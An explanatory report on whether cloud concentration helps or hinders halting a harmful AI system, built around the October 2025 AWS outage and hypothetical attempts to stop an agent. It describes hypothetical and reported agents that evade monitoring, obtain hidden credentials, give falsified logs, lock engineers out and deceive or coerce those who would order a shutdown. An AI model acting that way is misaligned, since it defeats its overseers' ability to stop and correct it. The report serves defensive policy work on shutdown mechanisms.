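# Cloud concentration and the ability to halt a misbehaving AI system

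## What halting a deployed AI system involves, and who runs the computers

Cloud computing means renting out computers over the internet. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, receive most of what businesses worldwide spend on it, and the best-known AI developers also rent from them. A few firms therefore run the computers behind a large share of the world's AI. For regulators and safety researchers, this raises the practical question of whether such concentration makes it easier or harder to stop a harmful AI system quickly.

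Cloud concentration might make it easier to halt a misbehaving AI system, because a few companies can shut off the computers and any government knows where to find those companies. One can argue about as easily that concentration makes halting harder. The same companies also run computers for hospitals, banks and shops, so a clumsy shutdown does wide damage, and a developer that rents from several of them can lose one and continue on the rest.

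Hyperscalers are the companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. A host is whoever owns or operates the computers on which an AI system runs, whether or not it is a hyperscaler. The developer trains a model, and the deployer, which may be a different firm, puts it to use. A halt is a deliberate stop of a deployed system, as distinct from an outage, which is an unintended loss of service.

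### What there is to stop

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To deploy the model, engineers copy the file onto many servers with AI chips. Each copy can answer requests without the others, so deleting any one of them leaves the rest running.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Roughly half of its computing that year went into answering users, and the rest went into research and training. Running a single copy of a model takes only a tiny fraction of that computing power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that because running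 a model takes far less computing power than training it, many more places could run a given system than could have trained it, and those places are smaller and harder to spot.

Customers reach copies of the model through an interface, software that checks the customer's key and passes each request to an available copy. Closing the interface cuts customers off from the model but leaves the weights where they are.

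In an agent, the model only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program, sending an email or moving money. To do this, the software needs tools and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that other computers accept as proof of permission. Credential revocation, which means cancelling those keys and accounts, can leave the model running at full speed but with access to very little.

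The parts of an AI agent can be on different companies' servers. A firm can run its agent's software on rented Microsoft servers, send each request to a model on Google's, and give the agent a password to a customer database on Amazon's. Someone trying to halt the agent would then have a different company to contact for each part.

### How a cloud keeps work running

Cloud companies work hard to keep work from stopping, and their methods shape what a halt can do. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, groups its data centres into regions, each a set of sites in one area that the company runs as a unit. According to AWS's *Understand resilience in Amazon EKS clusters*, a region contains several availability zones, which are physically separate and joined by fast network links. Customers can build applications that fail over between zones without interruption, meaning that work moves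 automatically to other machines when some fail.

AWS's *Zonal services* describes a customer who needs six servers and rents three in each of three zones, nine in all. If one zone fails, six servers remain and nobody has to set up new machines during the failure. This requires 50% more servers than the customer needs. If someone tried to halt the service by switching off one zone, they would remove only its spare capacity, and the service would keep running on the other six servers.

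AWS also separates a service's control plane from its data plane. The control plane starts, stops and changes resources and permissions, while the data plane does the running work, such as computing, storing data and answering requests. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classifies launching a new server as a control-plane action and the running server as part of the data plane. Launching a server takes many steps, including finding a physical machine with room, connecting it to the network, attaching storage and issuing credentials. Data planes are simpler than control planes, so they fail less often.

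If control planes are more likely to fail than data planes, running workloads should not depend on them. Engineers call this independence static stability. AWS's *Static stability* explains that once a server has started, it does not need the control plane to keep running, or even to reboot.

A hotel works in much the same way. The front desk, which checks guests in and issues and cancels key cards, is the control plane. The rooms, with their lights, water and battery-powered locks, are the data plane. If the desk staff walk out, guests' cards still open their doors, which is static stability. If a pipe bursts on the second floor and a standing arrangement moves those guests into spare rooms on the third, that is failover. But if a guest starts smashing the furniture while the desk is unstaffed, nobody can cancel his card.

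Deleting the rented server that an AI agent runs on is a control-plane action, and so is changing what an account may do. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating a role, attaching a policy to it and changing a password as control-plane actions in Amazon's identity service. When the control plane works, a host can stop a customer's machines with a few commands. When it is down, the agent and everything else keep running, and the people who want to stop the agent can't use their usual tools.

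### The five steps of a halt

The shutdown itself is a fairly small part of halting a deployed AI system. Somebody has to detect the harm, identify the system responsible and its host, and authorise a stop. Somebody then has to carry out the stop and verify that the system has stopped. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents much of this to policymakers as questions about where the incident comes from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism, how to reach them, and how to check the result.

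The developer or a victim may detect the misbehavior through their own monitoring. A victim typically sees network addresses, which point to a host. The host's billing records point to a customer, who may or may not know which model was behind the traffic. More companies may be involved, because the company that rents out a machine may not own it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from smaller cloud firms and rents it to its own customers.

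Authorising a stop depends partly on law and contract and partly on the decision-maker's nerve, because the evidence in the first hours is likely to be thin and a halt is certain to do some harm. The main harm is collateral disruption, which is damage to services that the halt did not target. Its extent depends largely on the mechanism chosen in the execution step.

Cloud engineering makes it harder to verify that an AI system has halted. Failover shifts work to other machines, and a rebooted server comes back automatically. Nothing one host does will affect a copy running at another. An agent that shows no activity may have stopped, may have moved, or may be waiting for a reply, and these can look the same from outside.

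Restarting also needs planning, because people who do not know how they would turn a system back on will be slow to turn it off. Services can depend on each other in circles, so that each needs another to be running before it can start. AWS lists preventing these circular dependencies among the ways it keeps its services able to recover. A company that uses an AI system in its login checks or monitoring could create one without noticing, and find after a halt that it needs the system running in order to restart it. Wiping a server destroys the logs that show what happened, so staff must save them first. They must also decide which credentials to reissue and which to leave revoked, since restoring compromised ones would bring back the problem.

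### From monitoring to the power cable

Colgan and colleagues sort the possible responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control into six levels, from least to most drastic.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or no human is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, credential revocation | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
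| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on computers outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private parties must act, one missed path is enough to fail, and the legal powers are a poor fit or untested |
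| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent reaches computers abroad |

Hosts are involved on the second rung, where a cloud provider can disconnect a customer or cancel its keys, and again on the fourth. Concentration among cloud companies matters most on these two rungs. It matters much less on the fifth and sixth, where the people who must act work for network carriers and electricity utilities.

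The Brown paper uses a hypothetical case to show how the earlier measures could all fail in one incident. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build but gives the developer no operational control over the resulting agent, so the developer cannot shut it down. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of them to revoke. Throughout this period it gives the firm falsified logs.

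The paper argues that the failures in this thought experiment, though they may seem unlikely to occur together, are not independent. A capable system could cause several of them by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown, or by compromising the computers that would relay the order. The paper also cites signs that the two lowest rungs are already under strain: agents in testing may be able to evade monitoring, and some have obtained and used credentials without their operators' knowledge. The paper openly limits its analysis to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up somewhere else, which is a large assumption. Cutting the power to a building is unlikely to work against an agent that moves faster than people can find it and issue an order.

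Feldgoise and colleagues sort emergency shutdowns by level, from the hardware and buildings up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more owners with the technical means to carry out a shutdown order, and the owner may well not be the developer. Owners at every level can act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network operator can block a single address or cut the connections between a great many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire site. The options therefore may not form a ladder in which each step is blunter than the one before.

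The level of an intervention does not by itself determine how much disruption it causes. A host that disconnects the few servers running one customer's agent acts at the fourth level and may disturb almost nobody, while a developer that shuts down a popular model everywhere acts at the third and may disturb millions. Acting narrowly requires knowing which machines to disconnect, which is why CSET's questions begin with the source of the incident. When a customer misuses a commercial model, finding the source may only require looking up an account. When an agent has escaped a test environment without its deployer noticing, CSET expects that a combination of broader measures may be necessary, with more coordination among the parties that control them.

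### Who owns the computers

Two sets of figures dominate discussion of cloud concentration, and they count different things.

One measure of concentration is spending. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, puts business spending on cloud infrastructure services worldwide at $168 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26% of the total, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, followed by Oracle and Alibaba with 4% each. The three leaders' combined share is 61%, compared with 63% in the same quarter of the previous year, according to *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025). On this measure, concentration is high and about flat, with Google gaining roughly what Amazon has lost. But the figure covers every kind of cloud work, including payrolls and web shops, so it is a poor guide to AI in particular.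 It can also mislead about who has the machines, because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now ranks among the top ten providers with 2% of the market but rents most of its computing power from the companies above it in the list.

Epoch AI estimates from chip counts that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different kinds of chips, it converts each into the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, about three quarters of that on chips Google designed.

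The chip figure is the more useful of the two for studying a halt because it concerns the right machines. However, it does not capture every chip, and it stops at the end of 2025, before a year of very fast building. It also includes Meta, which had no cloud business when Epoch AI compiled the figure, so part of the 71% was not for rent. Most importantly, it measures ownership rather than use. Epoch assigns a rented chip to the cloud company rather than to the AI developer renting it, and does not track where the chips are. The 71% figure therefore does not show how many companies would have to act to stop a particular model, which has to be worked out separately for each developer.

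### One model, several hosts

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it is preparing to go public and has to tell investors whom it depends on. The terms of its cloud contracts are in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and in later amendments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists these minimum commitments from the 2 November version: $121.3 billion to Google between April 2026 and July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft between November 2026 and June 2033. Together these are about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure.

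The rest goes to a longer list of companies. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약*, a Korean news report on the first filing, lists contracts of up to $86 billion with two younger cloud firms, Nscale and Lambda, and a five-year lease of equipment worth about $161 billion from the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, including a site in Memphis, and Forkast reports a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra for hydro-powered capacity in Norway. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a programme called Anthropic Direct as a way for Anthropic to set up its own data centres, but partner companies will find the land and power and manage the buildings. Those partners will therefore control physical access to the data centres.

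Anthropic connects these hosts with its own software, which decides what work runs on which chips at which cloud. Forlini reports that the software keeps costs down and reduces dependence on any one supplier. Forkast's article states the aim of the whole portfolio more strongly: "no single geopolitical or supply-chain failure can halt the company's inference engine" (inference is the running of models for users). This is good for customers, but it also means that a single host acting alone probably could not halt Claude, though it could stop the copies on its own machines.

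The payment terms can also deter a halt. Anthropic owes the three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach, though it can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrived. If Anthropic halted all its models for a long time, it would lose the income from them and still owe the minimums. The terms are a weak deterrent to a short halt, or to withdrawing one model among several, since the same chips can serve another model.

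The hosts have mixed motives. Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold shares in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. If one of them cut Anthropic off, it would damage its own investment and have to explain why it had disabled a competitor.

OpenAI has made no comparable filing, so the figures for it are less certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), from a news feed for investors, counts contracts at face value and includes upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. It lists about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, plus part of the $248 billion that Amazon has from OpenAI and Anthropic together. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. Oracle says its contract with OpenAI is fully funded, as Dina reported in November in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026).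 By the feed's count, OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's AI contracts, so the two companies depend on each other, and Oracle has a lot to lose by cutting off OpenAI's service.

The hyperscalers also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own interfaces, so a developer that closes its own interface does not necessarily cut off access through theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cautions that the developer may lack operational control over the computers used for these sales. Epoch is concerned with whether the developer could move those chips to research. Whether it could order a hyperscaler to stop serving a model is a separate question, which depends on the contract and the technical set-up.

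Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, by contrast, presumably works mostly on chips that Google owns, so the developer and host are in effect one firm. Fewer people would have to agree to a halt, but if the firm refused, there would be no independent host to turn to.

### Ownership, location and shared software

"Concentration" can refer to who owns the machines, where they are, or what software they share. Computing is often concentrated in one of these senses but not another.

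Concentration of ownership differs from concentration of location, since one company can own machines around the world and many owners can keep their machines at one site. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported a single lease with more than five times the power capacity of everything OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If the partners build the campus in full, OpenAI will have one more landlord, making its computing less concentrated by ownership, but a large part of that computing will be on one campus. Location matters for physical methods of halting a system because an operator or a utility can only act on a particular site.

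Shared software is the least visible of the three. AWS, Amazon's cloud, has many regions and builds the zones within them to fail separately. But according to BTW Media, which draws on AWS guidance, the control planes for AWS's identity service, account management and public domain name service (the internet's address book) each sit in a single region, often US-East-1. If that region fails, servers on other continents keep running, but customers may be unable to change permissions anywhere. A guide on AWS re:Post, Amazon's forum for its cloud customers, recommends planning recoveries that never need the control plane. This works for keeping a service running, but not for revoking a credential, which is a change that requires the control plane.

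Anthropic is close to the reverse case. It has many hosts, with sites in more than one country, but a single piece of its own software assigns work among them. Whoever runs that software can probably withdraw a model from most of the hosts' machines faster than any group of hosts could together. If the software failed or an agent got control of it, though, Anthropic would have to telephone its hosts one at a time.

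## The Amazon outage of October 2025: running machines, failing controls

Late on 19 October 2025, AWS's Northern Virginia region, US-East-1, began to fail. The region holds AWS's worldwide controls over identities and permissions, and Amazon took fourteen and a half hours to restore its services. Virtual machines already running there kept running, but many of the tools for changing or stopping them did not work. As far as is known, nobody was trying to halt a harmful AI system that night, but Amazon's published timeline is detailed enough to work out fairly closely what would have happened if someone had tried.

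The timeline is in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), which uses Pacific time. Amazon's statement on the day gives slightly different times, with engineers finding the cause by 12:26 AM instead of 12:38 AM and all services back to normal by 3:01 PM instead of 2:20 PM. The later summary is far more detailed and probably more reliable.

### How two programs emptied an address record

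DynamoDB is a database service used by many AWS customers and many of AWS's own services. To reach it, a program first looks up DynamoDB's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that are ready to answer. Those machines change constantly, so AWS automates updates to the DNS records. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses, called a plan. Another, the DNS Enactor, puts the plans into effect. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor, each in a different availability zone, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

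Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in force. One check is normally enough because applying a plan is usually quick.

On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow and was still working through plan 10 when the Planner had reached plan 60 (these numbers are invented for illustration). A second Enactor applied plan 60 everywhere and then began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same moment the slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, wrote plan 10 over plan 60 in DynamoDB's main record for the region. The clean-up then deleted plan 10 as too old, which removed every address from the live record. Engineers call this kind of bug a race condition because the outcome depends on the order in which the programs act.

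From 11:48 PM the record was empty, and programs that used it could not open new connections to DynamoDB. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan, so people had to repair it by hand. AWS's engineers identified DNS as the source by 12:38 AM. By 1:15 AM they had temporary fixes in place for some internal services, and by 2:25 AM they had restored all the DNS information. Some customers had to wait until 2:40 AM because their computers were still using a stored copy of the empty record.

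### Twelve hours of aftermath

The original fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes. The rest of the outage, almost twelve hours, came from systems that had fallen behind during the fault and could not catch up.

The most important of these belongs to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with others. Server managers, which AWS calls DropletWorkflow Manager, keep track of the physical servers. A server manager holds a lease, or time-limited claim, on each of its servers and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB. They began failing at 11:48 PM, and the leases gradually ran out over the next two and a half hours.

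When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the server managers began setting up new leases across the region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt went back into the queue as more work. The server managers were busy but made no progress, a condition called congestive collapse. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so its engineers cautiously tried several fixes. At 4:14 AM they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected server managers, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 AM every physical server in the region had a lease again.

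The next bottleneck was the network. A new virtual machine needs network settings before it can communicate. Network Manager, the system that distributes those settings, had a large backlog and was falling behind from 6:21 AM. Until 10:36 AM, customers could start new machines, but those machines could not reach anything.

The half-connected machines then disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many machines and regularly test whether each one is healthy. Tests on working machines failed, passed, then failed again, so the load balancers kept removing the machines and putting them back. The extra load slowed the testing system, which triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back into service, and at 2:09 PM they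 switched it on again. The last of the main services recovered at 2:20 PM, but operators were restoring some customers' data-analysis clusters until 4:05 AM the next day.

### Machines that ran but could not change state

AWS reports that virtual machines launched before the outage "remained healthy" throughout. Static stability, the design in which running work does not need the control plane, worked as intended. But AWS also reports that once a physical server's lease had run out, the server needed a new one before any virtual machine on it could change state. State changes include stopping, rebooting and deleting. A virtual machine on such a server would keep computing, and an ordinary command to stop it probably could not take effect until the server had a new lease, which would have been at 2:25 AM at the earliest and 5:28 AM at the latest.

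"Probably" is needed because AWS describes the lease requirement in general terms and doesn't say how many stop requests failed. Some machines clearly did stop, since AWS mentions a backlog of network updates for machines that customers or automated systems had terminated during the outage. At 7:04 AM, faulty health tests also caused automated systems to terminate machines belonging to Lambda, an AWS service that runs short programs on demand. Lambda ran short of capacity because launches were still unreliable. By then, AWS could delete machines more dependably than it could replace them. Stopping machines seems to have been hardest in the five hours or so before the leases came back.

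Companies that resell AWS capacity can add restrictions of their own. Aptible, a hosting firm, runs its customers' applications on AWS machines. Its *Operation failures due to AWS Outage* (2025) records that existing apps and databases worked normally all morning. By 8:44 AM Pacific time, however, Aptible had blocked all new operations in the region, because an operation that failed halfway could leave a customer's system in an in-between state. It lifted the block at about 11:55 AM. Aptible does not specify whether the block covered requests to shut an app down, but "all new operations" suggests that it did. For those three hours, a customer might have been unable to shut down a misbehaving app because of Aptible's precaution, even though AWS had recovered its leases long before.

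According to AWS's summary, the company disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition, and announced new tests of lease recovery and better limits on queued work. These changes should make a repeat shorter or less likely, but none of them gives customers a way to stop a machine whose server has lost its lease.

### Sign-in, credentials and support

Before stopping anything, a customer also had to reach the controls. The times below come from AWS's summary, except those for permission changes, which come from AWS's status messages copied in IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI* (2025).

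| Control | What went wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in to the web console | More failures for users with ordinary AWS identities; no access through single sign-on set up in Northern Virginia; errors for some other users signing in to other regions | 11:51 PM to 1:25 AM |
| Temporary credentials | Errors and delays in Northern Virginia | 11:51 PM to 1:19 AM, and again 8:31 to 9:59 AM |
| Support cases | Customers could not open, read or update them | 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM |
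| Changes to permissions | AWS warned of possible problems worldwide | Warning at 2:01 AM, recovery announced at 3:03 AM |
| Company-wide policy changes | Slow processing | Reported at 4:48 AM |

AWS had prepared its Support Center for a failure similar to the one that occurred on 20 October. The Support Center moved to another region as planned. It relies on a separate system for information about customers' accounts, and AWS had designed it to keep working if that system did not respond. Instead, that system returned invalid responses, which caused the Support Center to lock out legitimate customers.

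According to the summary, the temporary fixes of 1:15 AM also repaired AWS's "key internal tooling", which allowed the rest of the recovery to go ahead. So for about the first hour and a half, the AWS staff a customer would have asked for help were missing some of their own tools.

### Permissions that only Northern Virginia can change

The effects on permissions reached well beyond one region, because all AWS's commercial regions share the control plane in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's guidance on its identity service, each region checks requests against its own read-only copy of the rules. Permission changes go to Northern Virginia first and then spread to the copies.

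If Northern Virginia cannot accept changes, the copies keep applying the last rules they received. AWS warns that customers may then be unable to add, modify or remove identities and permissions, and that a recent change may not yet have taken effect. Long-term access keys keep working indefinitely, and programs can keep obtaining new temporary credentials from other regions for at least 24 hours. This works well for a service such as airline booking, but if a firm's agent in Frankfurt holds a long-term key, a fault in Virginia can leave the key valid and the firm unable to cancel it.

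Most of the obvious alternatives to revoking a key also depend on Northern Virginia. A company with many AWS accounts can set policies that restrict all of them at once. AWS notes that existing policies stay in force during a failure, but customers may not be able to change them. Closing an account depends on the region too. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* also lists changes to a customer's DNS records and to the access rules on individual storage containers, wherever the container is. Someone who gave up on revoking a key and tried to lock the files or redirect the traffic could therefore run into the same fault.

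AWS recommends creating an emergency administrator in advance, with the necessary permissions attached, and keeping the password in a vault. A person could then log in during an outage, but removing the agent's permissions would still require a change in Northern Virginia. Judging from AWS's design, a firm could prepare better for a halt by giving the agent only short-lived credentials that the firm's own system has to renew. To cut the agent off, the firm would stop renewing them and wait for the last set to expire, which requires no such change. The method fails if the agent can renew the credentials itself.

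An outage can also lock users out. A defect in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, made it look up users' groups in Northern Virginia when it ran a query. From 11:47 PM to 1:20 AM, customers in every region who used ordinary AWS identities could not run queries on it. An agent that depended on Redshift would have lost access without anyone deciding to revoke it. A failure of the permission controls can leave an agent's access stuck in place or remove it, depending on whether each service checks a local copy of the permissions or the distant original. Few customers are likely to know which one each of their services checks.

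### A decision to stop an agent at 1:00 AM

A hypothetical firm runs an AI agent on one virtual machine in Northern Virginia. The agent sends its requests to a model at another company and has a long-term AWS key to customer files in Ireland. At 1:00 AM on 20 October, the engineer on call sees the agent deleting those files and decides to stop it. In the status messages that IsDown copied, AWS had so far reported only errors in several services and possible trouble with support cases. It did not mention permission changes until an hour later.

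The engineer first tries to sign in to the web console. AWS states that sign-ins by ordinary users failed more often than usual until 1:25 AM, so some users probably got in after a few attempts. A firm that relied on AWS's single sign-on in Northern Virginia could not get in at all. An engineer with a stored access key could send commands directly, without the console. AWS reports no general failure of such keys, so they probably worked.

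The command to stop the machine would then have reached EC2, which AWS says was slow and returning more errors than usual. The command might have worked if the physical server still had its lease at 1:00 AM. AWS says only that leases ran out gradually between 11:48 PM and 2:24 AM, so the server may or may not have had one. If its lease had run out, the engineer would presumably have waited between 85 minutes and four and a half hours.

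Forcing the machine to stop would probably not have helped. *Amazon EC2 now supports force terminate for EC2 instances* (AWS, 2025) announced in August 2025 that customers could force the deletion of a machine that is stuck shutting down. AWS built the feature for frozen operating systems and faulty hardware, and a forced deletion is still a change of state, so it presumably needs the lease as well. According to AWS's troubleshooting advice, EC2 will force a stuck deletion through on its own "within a few hours", but an agent that is deleting files could do a lot of damage in that time. *EC2 Instance Stuck in "Stopping" State after AWS Issue Last Night (MST)* (Timm, 2026), a customer's complaint after a much smaller fault in the same region, describes a machine that ignored both the ordinary and the forced stop commands and then spent over an hour stuck in deletion. Timm also could not open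 a technical support case. This is one anecdote about a different failure, but it shows that a machine can get stuck in this way after AWS has declared a problem solved.

The engineer could instead log in to the machine and end the agent's program. AWS states that running machines were unaffected, so this would probably have worked at 1:00 AM, provided the engineer had a login that did not pass through AWS's identity controls and the agent had not locked the engineer out. IsDown's list of affected services includes Systems Manager, an AWS tool for running commands on machines remotely, so a firm that relied on it might not have been able to end the program this way. Shutting down the whole operating system from inside the machine would probably have worked too. But AWS says its systems use the lease to register such shutdowns, so EC2 might have kept listing the machine as running, and anyone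 checking from the console could have concluded that the halt had failed.

It is harder to tell whether the firm could have blocked the machine's network traffic. It could have tried to change its firewall rules through EC2, but EC2 was returning errors. AWS says the outage delayed network updates for new and deleted machines, but does not mention rule changes for existing ones. Cancelling the agent's AWS key would have required a change in Northern Virginia. AWS's messages suggest that this was unreliable at 1:00 AM, and the company did not announce a recovery until 3:03 AM. Changing the access rules on the files would have run into the same problem, even though the files were in Ireland, where nothing had broken.

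The firm could not have opened a support case either. A large customer might have had the phone number of someone at AWS, but at 1:00 AM AWS's staff were still without their own tools, which they regained at 1:15.

The company that supplies the model could also have cancelled the agent's key to it, which would have left the machine in Virginia running with nothing to direct it. The AWS outage would not have directly affected this, provided the supplier did not itself depend on Northern Virginia. Ending the program from inside and cancelling access to the model look like the two methods most likely to have worked at 1:00 AM, and neither relies on AWS's controls.

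A more capable or better-equipped agent could block both routes. If it ran an open-weight model on the same machine, the firm would have no outside supplier to call, and the engineer could not log in if the agent had also changed the machine's passwords. The firm would then have depended on AWS's controls, and might have waited until 5:28 AM. The outage would also have made it hard for the agent to launch more machines in Northern Virginia that night, though launching them in other regions would have been easier.

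Finding out what the agent had done would also have taken longer. AWS reported a backlog in CloudTrail, its log of activity in customers' accounts. At 5:48 AM new entries were arriving normally, but AWS was still working through the old ones.

Outages on this scale are rare. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Roman Siewko, a consultant, who put availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025, or about 14 hours of failure, and 99.95% over five years. If the need for a halt arose at a random time, the chance that it fell during an outage would be about 1 in 600 on the one-year figure and 1 in 2,000 on the five-year figure, which is reassuring for most incidents.

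The calculation assumes that the outage and the incident are independent. An agent that caused the outage, or waited for one, would break that assumption. An emergency in which thousands of customers tried to stop their machines at once might also break it, since the October outage lasted as long as it did partly because AWS's systems could not cope with a surge of their own work. AWS reported a similar failure in December 2021, when a network fault in the same region did not affect running machines but caused the commands for managing them to return errors. Five of the six entries on AWS's list of major events from November 2020 to October 2025 are for Northern Virginia.

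### Which AI services failed

Several AI services became unavailable during the outage. Perplexity, an AI search company, went down completely. Oman Observer's *Amazon's cloud unit reports outage, several websites affected* (2025) quoted a post in which its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that users began losing access to ChatGPT shortly after midnight and that Amazon's own assistant, Alexa+, had trouble. IsDown's list of affected AWS services includes Bedrock, through which Amazon sells access to AI models, and SageMaker, which customers use to build and run their own. The list has well over a hundred entries and does not show how badly each service was affected.

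OpenAI's models may have kept running while users could not reach ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Single Sign On (SSO) login issues* (2025) describes a partial outage in which users could not log in and some did not receive their one-time codes by text message. If its times are in UTC, as seems likely, the outage ran from 1:39 to 3:10 AM Pacific time. OpenAI names no cause, and the log does not account for the trouble just after midnight. A login failure keeps users from reaching a model but does not stop the copies already running. It could also have hindered a halt, because an administrator who used single sign-on might have been unable to log in to cancel an agent's key at OpenAI.

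Claude seems to have worked normally during the worst hours of the outage. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) records an eight-minute interruption of Claude's website, from 11:04 to 11:12 AM Pacific time. Anthropic traced it to a faulty update of an edge proxy, a server that receives users' requests before passing them on, and fixed it by undoing the update. Nothing in the log connects the interruption with AWS.

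Associated Press' *Anthropic has signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Google to boost computing power* (2025), published three days after the outage, described Claude as running on chips from Google, Nvidia and Amazon, with Amazon as Anthropic's primary cloud. Anthropic therefore had somewhere else to send its work during the outage. It had less capacity there than it has now, because the large expansion that the article covers, and that Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) announced, was to come into use in 2026.

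A simpler explanation is that copies of Claude kept answering requests on AWS machines that were already running, since those machines stayed up. They could have done so even if Anthropic had used no other cloud, as long as they did not need DynamoDB or new machines. Anthropic may also have kept much of its AWS capacity outside Northern Virginia. Choosing between these explanations would require an hourly record of which cloud answered Claude's requests that night, which Anthropic's incident log does not include.

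## Emergency switches used at Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025

During the Amazon outage, running machines stayed up, but the means of stopping them often failed. Google Cloud and Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other firms' websites, also had large outages in 2025. In several of these, engineers used emergency switches they had built in advance. An emergency switch, also called a kill switch or a red button, turns off one part of a running system without anyone having to write or install new software.

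These switches turned off parts of the companies' own code, not an AI system. That is easier than halting an agent, because the code did nothing to keep itself running and the engineers controlled all of it. But the detailed timelines both companies published show how long a prepared stop can take and some of the ways it can go wrong.

### Google's red button

Before Google Cloud acts on a request, software called Service Control checks whether the customer is allowed to make it and is within its quota, a limit on how much of a service the customer can use. Each region runs its own Service Control with its own database of policies. Google copies policy changes to every region almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide.

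Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the outage of 12 June 2025, along with the updates Google posted that day. The fault was in code for extra quota checks, which Google had added to Service Control on 29 May. Google installed the code one region at a time, which is the usual way to catch a bad change before it does much damage. The fault didn't show up then because the faulty part of the code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody had made one yet.

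At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update put a policy with blank fields into the database. Copies reached every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control crashed when it tried to read the blank fields, restarted, and crashed again. Customers' requests to dozens of Google services returned errors.

The new quota checks had come with a "red button", a switch that turned off only that part of the code. Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The switch was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout was complete within 40. The bad policy had spread in seconds, but Google needed another half hour after finding the cause to apply the switch everywhere.

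Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, many copies of Service Control restarted at about the same time and overloaded the database table they all read their policies from. Programmers normally prevent this with randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay so that the copies don't all retry at once. Service Control didn't have this. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at once and send some traffic to other databases, and us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

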